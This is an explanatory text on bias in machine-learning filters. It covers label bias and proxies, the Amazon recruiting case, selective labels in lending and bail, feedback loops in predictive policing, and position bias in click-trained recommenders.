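Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels in Adult raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. In Folktables, a set of census survey records on employment, flipping the same share left the gap at 0.05, and flipping every positive label raised it only to 0.09, which could be due to chance. When proxies are weak, the filter can't separate the people whose labels were flipped from everyone else, so it scores everyone slightly lower. In Folktables, German credit and COMPAS, the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell.

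The datasets differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies, so comparing them gives only suggestive evidence. The researchers therefore also deleted features one at a time within single datasets, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute. The more features they deleted, the less harm the flipped labels did, and the effect was larger in Adult than in Folktables. This is better evidence that the proxies carry the bias. Adult is a rather extreme case, however, because its family relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which come close to recording sex and marital status a second time.

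Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data usually changed the gap little, although people often blame unfair filters on a shortage of data about minorities. The clear exceptions were sex in the Adult dataset, where the gap rose to 0.21, and sex in the X-ray data, where it rose from 0.01 to 0.06. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons, though most of those differences were within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest saving scarce data on such groups for testing.

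The experiment simulates an idealised form of prejudice. It flipped labels at random among a group's positive cases, while real selectors may be harsher on some members than on others. The "original" labels may also be biased, as the arrest records behind COMPAS are.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The most often cited example of a missing attribute returning through other features is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

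By 2015 Amazon had realised that its scores for candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not neutral between men and women. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

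This fits the derivation well. A phrase about women gets a negative weight, and if someone sets that weight to zero, the weights on the verbs can reproduce part of its effect. But no published figures show whether this happened, how large the penalties were, or whether the models ever included the candidates' sex as a feature.

It isn't clear what the label was. Dastin reports that the models learned from résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men, and later accounts usually treat the shortage of women as the explanation. If the label was whether Amazon hired the applicant, the shortage alone explains nothing. β must also differ from zero, which means that Amazon had hired men more readily than women with similar résumés. If the models instead scored people by their resemblance to past applicants, any word rare among those applicants could count against a candidate, even at a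 company that had treated women fairly. The second explanation is possible because the team wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting, but the published facts aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The tool's influence on hiring is also disputed. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) presents this statement as a denial of the sources' account. According to Dastin, Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations.

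Bias may not have been the main reason for closing the project. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and some of Dastin's sources described the results as almost random. The case is reasonable evidence that a filter can pick up cues to sex from ordinary text, but we can learn little from it about how strong the effect is or how many women it harmed.

### Deleting the proxies as well

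If deleting the attribute isn't enough, an organisation can also delete the features that reveal it. This works when one feature carries most of the information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that deleting the single feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the unfairness of a filter trained on the Adult dataset. In Folktables, where no feature revealed much about ethnicity, a similar deletion barely made a difference.

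In richer data, when one feature is removed, the weight moves to the next. Prince and Schwarcz's 2020 law-review article on proxy discrimination, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Prince & Schwarcz article on how AI is a game-changer for proxy discrimination*, lists a ban on obvious proxies among the ineffective solutions, because a system without the intuitive proxies will find less intuitive ones. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) describes the same sequence for a lender that forbids its system to use postcodes. Training turns up features that correlate with race slightly less well, and if the lender forbids those too, training turns up others.

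Barocas and Selbst argue that features relevant to a decision often reveal group membership too, so deleting them makes the filter less accurate. They conclude that avoiding systematic disadvantage means reducing "the overall accuracy of all determinations". This is a serious objection when the labels are sound, but a much weaker one when they are biased. In the club example, a filter that doesn't use the club as a feature predicts the panel's verdicts less well but is no worse at finding qualified people.

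An organisation with a short list of things to assess can avoid having to find and delete proxies by using only those features, as Isley and colleagues did with their 396 measures. A lender with thousands of variables needs a rule for deciding which to delete. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law-review article, observes that a programmer who wants to remove all racial proxies must first know what one is, and that the definition is far from obvious.

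### Giving the attribute back

The omitted-variable formula suggests putting the attribute into the training data, although this seems backwards. In the club example, a filter trained on both group and club membership learns a weight of 0.30 for the group and zero for the club, because within each group the panel had accepted club members and non-members at the same rate. The organisation can then score everyone using the same value for group membership. All applicants get 45%, which is right for people who are equally qualified. One strategy Prince and Schwarcz offer is to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted features.

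This method requires a record of each past applicant's group, though not of each new applicant's. It fails if some feature correlates so closely with group that their two weights can't be estimated separately. It also removes the whole difference β, whether it came from prejudice or from a real difference in qualifications.

Other methods use the attribute during training to push the filter towards equal results for both groups, then produce a rule that doesn't take it as an input. In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argue that such a rule can favour a group only through features that correlate with membership, so it still treats the groups differently and also treats members of the same group differently from one another.

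Suppose an organisation wants to raise B's average score by 10 points relative to A's. If it may use each person's group, it adds 10 points for each member of B. If it can use only club membership, it has to give the bonus to non-members, who include 80% of B but also 20% of A. A bonus of b raises B's average by 0.8b and A's by 0.2b, so b has to be about 17 points. Members of B who belong to the club get nothing, and the people in A outside the club get 17 points that nobody intended for them.

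Lipton and colleagues would rather use the attribute openly, with a separate cut-off for each group, which they show loses less accuracy for the same degree of equality. The obstacle is American law, which distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more than another). Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the resulting paradox that a decision-maker must ignore the attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. He proposes altering the training data before anyone builds a filter from them. The attribute is then used at an earlier stage and not applied directly to any individual's application, but someone still has to decide how the data would have looked without the injustice.

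### Measuring how much a feature reveals

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), an analysis of European Union law, distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use, which are often confused. A feature has proxy capacity to the extent that someone could recreate the protected attribute from it. Proxy use occurs when the filter actually relies on that feature. The article argues that a filter discriminates directly only if both are present. Direct discrimination in EU law generally has no defence of objective justification, so a filter that commits it is usually unlawful, however accurate it is.

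In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposed a way to measure a feature's proxy capacity and reduce it without deleting the feature. The test divides the feature's values into regions and finds the one where members of the protected group are most concentrated, because an average across regions can hide that concentration. For example, few women's résumés mention a women's chess club, so the phrase correlates only slightly with sex overall, but a résumé that contains it almost certainly belongs to a woman.

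The threshold has to allow for the size of the group. Suppose that a lender flagged a feature whenever members made up 95% of some region. If the group is half of all applicants, a value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it to reach that level. If the group is 3% of applicants, the value must be about 614 times as common, so proxies for small minorities would nearly always pass. Sharma fixes this ratio, B, and calculates the threshold from it:

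T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

π is the group's share of all applicants. When B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

A feature that fails the test goes to an adjuster, a second model that calculates a correction to it from the applicant's other features. Training lowers the highest concentration and penalises large corrections, so the feature keeps some of its useful information. Sharma's example is the length of a borrower's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but also reveals age. Capping the length would hide which borrowers are old but still distinguish new borrowers from established ones. On synthetic and public data, filters predicted better with adjusted features than with those features deleted. Sharma works for Upstart, a lender with an interest in keeping predictive features, although the paper states that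 its views are the author's own.

The test would miss the club because four-fifths of its members belong to group A, which makes membership only 4 times as common there as in group B, far below the threshold of 19. It would also miss the hundred or so magazine subscriptions, since it checks each feature separately and each subscription is only 1.5 times as common in one group. A lower threshold would catch the club, but also many features that lenders consider ordinary. Sharma leaves the choice of threshold to each organisation and suggests using features already accepted in the field as a guide, such as credit scores, which differ clearly between demographic groups. This makes an organisation's decisions consistent, but it assumes that those features should be accepted.

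### When a correlated feature counts as a reason

A lender will defend using income because it predicts repayment, while a critic may call income a proxy for race. Johnson, Foster and Stine wrote in *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables* (2016) that research on fair prediction had reached an impasse over where explainable differences end and discrimination begins. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls the question of what makes a feature a proxy "the hard proxy problem" in a 2025 paper of that name. This question is separate from the practical problem of removing proxies from a filter.

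Hellman compares three accounts of what makes a feature a proxy. In Prince and Schwarcz's statistical account, a feature is a proxy if it stops predicting the outcome once one controls for the protected attribute. In their example, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's system uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it reveals the genes, so it is a proxy, and its γ in the formula above is zero.

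A postcode reflects wealth and income as well as race, so it would still predict loan repayment among borrowers of the same race. A statistical test that counts a feature as a proxy for race only if it stops being predictive within each racial group would therefore exclude postcodes, even if a bank that relies on them turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers.

Gabbrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy for a group if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that group. Postcodes can qualify, because discrimination helped to determine who lives where. The feature need not correlate with the group today, and Johnson calls the focus on correlation "a red herring". Hellman objects that membership of the Facebook group for people with a genetic disease would then not count as a proxy, since they would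 seek one another's company even in a perfectly just society.

In American constitutional law, discrimination depends on intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil-service jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, learned filters would almost never count as using proxies, because hardly anyone instructs a system to look for them.

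Whether the club in the worked example counts as a proxy depends on the test. It is a proxy by the statistical test, because membership predicts nothing once a person's group is known. By the historical test, the answer depends on why so few members of B belong, and it would change if the club had once refused them. The club is not a proxy by the test of intention.

Hellman doubts that there is a fact about what a proxy really is, because all three accounts describe ways in which people use the word. She thinks the useful question is whether, morally and legally, to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and on why the law protects some attributes and not others. If discrimination means acting for a certain reason, only intended proxies count, but if it is enough that the attribute caused the treatment,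 any of the accounts could be right. She criticises Johnson for testing a supposedly descriptive theory on cases that "feel morally dubious", since the theory may then only identify cases that people disapprove of.

That criticism seems fair, but Hellman's position gives a developer no answer until people settle two old disputes about discrimination. She thinks that causes matter, and that race and sex deserve protection because distinctions based on them are especially likely to express contempt. A proxy should then count if it carries a similar message. This test works better for attending a women's college or using a wheelchair than for a combination of a hundred magazine subscriptions, which has no public meaning but could still sort people by race almost without error. In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) examine the extreme case, a criminal-sentencing tool that is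 not given race but learns a perfect proxy for it. The probability P(S = 1 | x) is then either 0 or 1 for every defendant, and the tool gives the same scores it would have given with race in the data.

None of these theories helps the fifth of group A who are outside the club. They are as well qualified as everyone else, and the filter rejects them all because of a feature unrelated to merit, but they belong to the group the panel preferred.

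## What happens when outcomes exist only for those once accepted

A filter can learn something false even from correct labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a label at all. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. An employer sees the work of only the people it hires, and a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such outcomes selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists fields where researchers have found the problem, including hiring, medical testing, child welfare, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

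Let Y be 1 if an applicant repays, and let X be everything in the applicant's file. Training on past loans estimates P(Y = 1 | X, accepted). The bank needs P(Y = 1 | X), since it will use the filter on everyone who applies. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(Y = 1 | X, accepted) = P(Y = 1 | X) · P(accepted | X, Y = 1) / P(accepted | X)

Among applicants with the same file, the fraction is the bank's acceptance rate for future repayers divided by its acceptance rate for everyone. It equals 1 if the bank decided by the file alone or at random. It rises above 1 when loan officers notice something relevant that the file omits. So the better the officers' unrecorded judgement was, the more the records exaggerate how often people with that file repay.

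### Two equal groups with unequal records

Suppose that all applicants have identical files, but half the applicants in both group A and group B have an unrecorded strength, such as a relative who would help in a bad month. These applicants repay 90% of the time and the others 60%, so each group averages 75%. The bank accepted everyone in A but only the strong half of B, so its records show repayment of 75% for A and 90% for B. In the formula, the bank accepted 60% of the B applicants who would repay and 50% of all B applicants, so the fraction is 1.2, and 1.2 times 75% is 90%.

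A filter trained on these records favours B, the group the bank had treated more strictly. Once the bank accepts B's applicants on the filter's score, without the officers' screening, 75% of them will repay, rather than 90%.

The error can just as easily favour A. For example, officers who know A's neighbourhoods well and B's hardly at all might accept the stronger half of A's applicants and pick half of B's more or less at random.

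| Whom the bank accepted | Recorded repayment, A | Recorded repayment, B | True repayment, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A, strong half of B | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Strong half of A, random half of B | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| All of A, nobody from B | 75% | no record | 75% |

In the middle row the bank accepted exactly half of each group, so a comparison of acceptance rates would have found nothing wrong.

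In the last row, the records are consistent with any repayment rate for B between 0 and 100%. A filter trained on A's loans will still score an applicant from B, and that score will look no different from one based on thousands of cases.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the members who resemble the missing people. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain why this often fails when outcomes exist only for accepted cases, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If experts always reject a certain kind of case, there are no accepted cases of that kind to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling the gap by treating decisions on which the experts reliably agree as if they were outcomes. This is sensible if the experts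 agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the method adds that prejudice to the training labels.

### Missing repayment records in credit

A lender can lack outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company granted 53,367 of these loans, and 8,644 borrowers defaulted, about 16%. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants, 86% of the total, would have defaulted. The features recorded for the two groups also differ. Rejected applicants' records give the amount requested, while borrowers' records give the amount of the loan, which the credit department may already have reduced.

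The harm this does depends on why the outcomes are missing. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, apply a standard distinction to lending. Outcomes are "missing at random" if acceptance depended only on recorded features, as when a bank always followed its scorecard. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and a model such as logistic regression needs no correction. Outcomes are "missing not at random" if acceptance also depended on something relevant that was not recorded, for instance when staff overrode the scorecard after learning of a court judgment against the applicant.

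Kozodoi and colleagues give another example, in which a bank once used a feature that privacy rules now forbid. The old decisions then depended on information the new model doesn't have. Deleting sex or ethnicity from the records of a bank that used to consider them could create the same problem. In the example above, the model would then associate group B's higher recorded repayment with whatever features serve as proxies for membership of B.

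Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes by reject inference, guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the training data. In the simplest version, a model trained on accepted applicants scores the rejected ones, and everyone beyond a cut-off is labelled a defaulter, so any mistake in the model goes into its next training set. Another version, parcelling, assumes that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores, but the lender has to choose how much more often.

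Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods properly because they had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. Reject inference improved the scorecards only modestly. The larger gain came from better testing. Testing only on accepted clients overstates a scorecard's accuracy, since an earlier scorecard rated those clients the safest. The researchers instead included rejected applicants in the test, repeatedly drew plausible outcomes for them and averaged the results. Using this evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

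A check without such a sample can easily become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high-risk and none low-risk, and the study concludes that the rejections were based on genuine credit risk. The result shows that the rejected businesses resembled approved ones that had repaid badly. But none of the 264 received a loan, so the test could not have revealed a group of good borrowers whom the lender always turned away.

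### Strict and lenient judges

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than people do. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. In bail cases, researchers partly got around this problem by using differences between judges.

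Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, compares an algorithm with a strict judge by using defendants whom a lenient judge released. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of its judges. A lenient judge releases 900 and a strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 fail to appear for trial. The researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 by the algorithm's prediction of risk and remove the 200 riskiest. They know how all the remaining 700 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If only 90 of these failed to appear, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

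The algorithm only jails additional people, so the researchers never need the outcome of a defendant who stayed in jail. But they can't evaluate any policy that releases more than 90% of defendants, and the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge remain in jail throughout. If that judge jailed some of them because of their behaviour in court, the algorithm's results partly reflect screening it could not have done alone.

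*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one of its simulated policies, release decisions based on an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts, so the researchers also looked at violent crime and race. They found that every category of crime fell and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

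These are simulations of a policy that no court had adopted, but they are good evidence that the judges' unrecorded knowledge did not make up for their prediction errors. Later work on New York supports this conclusion. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, from Courthouse News, reports economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants pose.

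### How retraining closes a loop

When an organisation retrains its filter on cases that the filter itself let through, rather than on cases someone else selected, it creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it is next trained on.

Retraining a bank's loan filter only on the loans it approved corrects some errors and preserves others. If the filter overestimates how likely a group's members are to repay, the bank lends to them, some default, and retraining lowers the estimate. If the filter underestimates how likely they are to repay, the bank turns them away and never collects the repayments that would have raised the estimate.

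Suppose a bank lends to any group with a recorded repayment rate of at least 70%, and members of a new group repay 75% of the time. After ten loans, there is a 22% chance that six or fewer borrowers have repaid. The bank then stops lending to the group, so the record stays at 60% or less permanently. If the bank had waited for 100 loans before deciding, the chance of a record below 70% would have been about 10%. Even without any prejudice, small and newly arrived groups are therefore most at risk.

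Reject inference may not break the loop. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that over repeated retraining such methods can raise accuracy while recall (the true positive rate) collapses. This can happen because defaults are rare. The citing paper examines records from a German bank where 169 of 4,000 borrowers defaulted. A model that predicted no defaults there would be right 96% of the time but have a recall of zero.

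### The Oakland simulation

The best-known studies of such loops concern predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to direct patrols. Officers discover offences mainly where they patrol, so the patrols produce part of the data for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading American vendor, to drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in area r at time t as

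λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum adds a boost for each past incident, recorded at time tᵢ, that fades as time passes. The constant θ sets the size of the boost and ω how fast it fades. Race is not a feature, but places differ in who lives there.

For comparison, Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When they ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, they found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The algorithm reproduced the unevenness in the police records, and this result does not yet involve a feedback loop.

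They then added the feedback loop by assuming that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and fed those extra incidents back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently, and that the loop appears whether or not their map of drug users is accurate. She is right about the loop, but its strength depends on the assumed 20%. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had given to a police force.

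### An urn model of patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the loop simply enough to prove how it behaves. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the corresponding area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

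Suppose that both areas have the same crime rate. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value, not necessarily one half, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the record is short, the outcome depends mostly on chance. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, and there is a 20% chance that one of the areas ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share will probably stay near 60%, so a longer record tends to preserve the old imbalance.

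Now let the probability of discovering a crime be λ_A on a visit to A and λ_B on a visit to B. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The officer goes to the area with more crime more often and finds more crime on each visit, so that area's share of patrols grows. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share tends to 100%, however small the difference in crime rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets every patrol in the urn model, though it should get only 52%.

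The runaway can take a very long time. In this urn, the number of black balls grows roughly as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones. Starting from ten of each, it would typically take hundreds of billions of recorded incidents before B received 90% of the patrols. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more and the system forgets old records. In a simulation with Oakland's figures, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the urn was sending all patrols to the busier of two areas within 1,000 days, although that area's correct share was 56.7%.

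Residents also report crimes, and their calls don't depend on where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports weaken the runaway feedback but don't remove it. By their formula, if reports and discoveries count equally and both follow the true rates, B's share in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6%, which is only a small error. But the error is this small because the reporting is accurate, and in practice residents of different areas are not equally willing to call the police.

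### Discarding records to correct the count

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose needs one more draw. After the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. The chance of adding a red ball is now

(n_A / N) · λ_A · (n_B / N)

and the chance of adding a black one is

(n_B / N) · λ_B · (n_A / N)

where N is the total number of balls. The counts are the same in both expressions, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, and the urn learns the true ratio of the crime rates.

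One way to correct for uneven patrols is to discard more records from places that police visit more. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on one day in ten in each. The raw count is 90 to 10, although the rates are equal. Keeping a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's leaves 9 of each, but discards 82 of the 100 records. Giving records from more heavily patrolled places less weight corrects the imbalance without discarding any.

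Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol's algorithm, changing only its input data. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio, though still with a lot of noise. The method corrects for how often police visit an area, but not for what they do there. If officers search more people per visit in A, A's discovery rate will be too high and the corrected urn will settle on the wrong ratio.

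In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the software with the older method it replaces, "hot spots" policing, in which police use simple statistics to find areas with much recorded crime. In a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods. The direction of a loop therefore depends on the local records and may differ from the one in Oakland.

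There is little evidence from real patrols. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. This suggests that the software did not increase racial disparities in arrests in the short term. The trial can't show that either set of hotspots was fair, and it did not measure the effects of years of retraining.

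### The price of seeing the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to accept some applicants at random, whatever their score. The lender then has outcomes for people it would have rejected, which it can use for both training and testing. To estimate a repayment rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, it would need about 370 such loans, and about 150 of them would default. Defaulting would also harm the borrowers. An employer using this method would have to hire people it expects to fail, and a court would have to release defendants it considers dangerous, putting strangers at risk.

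An organisation can reduce the harm by accepting more cases early on. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) studied a decision-maker who weighs the losses from learning against later benefits. If all cases look alike, the best policy is a threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. An early acceptance is worth some expected loss because it can improve every later decision. The bank that stopped lending to a group after ten loans did the opposite.

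Comparing existing decision-makers causes no extra defaults, but it works only if cases reach them more or less at random and some of them are lenient. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines what these differences can establish and finds that an exact answer requires assumptions that are too strong. Automation also removes this source of evidence, because a bank that replaces 50 loan officers with one filter no longer has a lenient officer to learn from.

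A bank can also give up on a single answer and calculate bounds. If it accepted a share a of a group, and a share r of those repaid, the repayment rate of the whole group must lie between

a · r  and  a · r + (1 − a)

The lower bound is the repayment rate if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, and the upper bound is the rate if every one would have repaid. For group B in the first example, where the bank accepted half and 90% of those repaid, the range is 45% to 95%. This range contains the true rate of 75% and doesn't support the conclusion that B repays better than A. By the same reasoning, the default rate for LendingClub's 2012 applicants could be anywhere from 2.2% to 88.6%.

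Bounds this wide are useless for setting a cut-off, so researchers add assumptions to narrow them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives ranges for the case where a judge saw information that is not in the file. It gets exact figures only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance. *The price of a weak shadow variable* examines a correction that relies on a feature related to repayment but unrelated to acceptance among applicants with the same repayment outcome. It concludes that the German bank's data do not identify what the correction is meant to correct.

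Accepting more applicants narrows the range without any such assumption. If one of the bank's officers, who handled a random share of the files, had accepted all of B's strong applicants and four in five of the others, 77% of the accepted applicants would have repaid, and the bounds for B would be 69% and 79%.

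## How recommenders turn clicks into preferences nobody chose

A bank knows that it has no repayment record for an applicant it rejected. A recommender's records are more ambiguous, because a missing click can mean that the user passed over an item or never saw it. Most recommenders still learn from clicks, purchases and viewing times, which are called implicit feedback, in contrast to explicit feedback such as star ratings. Implicit feedback is plentiful and inexpensive to collect. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that it also comes from the users themselves rather than from hired experts who have to guess what a searcher meant.

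The label in this kind of historical data is whether the user clicked, which is supposed to record whether the user wanted the item. The two differ systematically because people can only click on what they see, and the previous version of the recommender largely decided what they saw.

### Separating what people saw from what they wanted

A simple model divides the chance of a click into two parts:

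P(click) = P(seen at that rank) × P(relevant if seen)

Suppose users click on an item whenever they see it and find it relevant, and never otherwise. Suppose also that a site places item A near the top of a page, where 80% of users see it, and item B further down, where 20% do.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see the item | 80% | 20% |
| Those who find it relevant, once they see it | 30% | 50% |
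| Clicks per 100 users | 24 | 10 |
| Clicks divided by the chance of being seen | 30 | 50 |

A site that ranks by clicks will put A first, although more people would want B. Dividing each item's click count by the chance that a user saw it puts B first.

Statisticians call this correction inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that a user saw the item. Each click on B counts as five because it represents the user who clicked and four more who would have clicked if they had seen it. Each click on A counts as 1.25. If p is the propensity and r the relevance, the expected number of clicks per user is p · r, and dividing by p leaves r.

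Joachims and colleagues built this correction into the training of a search engine. Their method looks for the ranking rule S that minimises

(1/n) · Σ (rank that S gives the clicked item) / (propensity of the rank where the user found it)

with the sum taken over all recorded clicks. A good rule puts items that people clicked near the top, and the clicks that matter most are on items that people found in spite of a poor position. Only clicks enter the formula, so nobody has to decide what a missing click meant.

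### What the correction costs

Items that few people see produce few clicks, and multiplying a small count by a large weight also multiplies its random error. For n users, the standard deviation of the corrected figure is

√( r(1 − pr) / (np) )

With 100 users, that is about 5 percentage points for A and 15 for B, so the corrected figures will rank the two items in the wrong order about one time in ten. With 1,000 users, this almost never happens.

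A common way to reduce the noise is clipping, which sets a minimum value for the propensities. With a minimum of 40%, each click on B counts as 2.5 rather than 5, and the standard deviation of B's figure falls by half. But the figure also drops from 50 to 25, below A's 30, so A ranks above B again.

Joachims and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected training on clicks simulated from a large set of search results that human judges had rated. With little data, the uncorrected ranker did better because it was less noisy. It then stopped improving even as they added more clicks, while the corrected ranker approached the quality of one trained on the judges' own ratings. The corrected ranker kept its advantage even when almost 60% of clicks were on irrelevant results, because such clicks do not change which ranking is best as long as users who see an item are more likely to click it if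 it is relevant.

Knowing the propensities is the harder requirement, since a website has no record of where its visitors looked. In the example, assuming that 40% of users saw B would put its estimated relevance at 25%, while assuming that 10% did would put it at 100%. In the simulations, overestimating small propensities did limited harm, but underestimating them could make the ranking much worse.

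A small experiment can estimate how much attention each position gets relative to the top one. For some users, the site swaps the top result with one from a randomly chosen lower position. If 30% of users click on an item at the top and 6% click on the same item in tenth place, the tenth place gets a fifth as much attention. These ratios are enough to train a ranker, because multiplying every position's estimated chance of being examined by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles and estimated that users examined the lowest positions about 12% as often as the top one. They then trained a ranker on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days, and it significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison.

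Users may also click on the top result because they trust the search engine, even after seeing the others. A swap experiment can't separate this trust from attention, so the model needs an extra term for it.

*Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) avoids propensities. One model uses each item's features to predict the rank the old system gave it. The difference between the actual and predicted rank reflects whatever else moved the item, such as chance or personalisation. A second model predicts clicks from the features and these differences, which lets it separate the effect of placement from that of relevance. Islam reports better rankings than existing corrections produce on three benchmark datasets and one large industrial dataset. The method matters for companies that are unwilling to shuffle their results, even for a few users.

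### Position bias

Position bias, the extra attention an item gets from its place in a list, can make an early ranking permanent. Suppose a site always puts the item with more clicks where 80% of users see it, and the other item where 20% do. The lower item can overtake the top one only if the users who see it are more than four times as likely to click. If 30% of users want the top item, no rival can overtake it, because even an item that everyone wants would get only 20 clicks per 100 users, compared with 24 for the top item.

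If B had started on top, it would have received 40 clicks and A only 6. The users' tastes are the same in both cases, but each click record seems to confirm the starting ranking.

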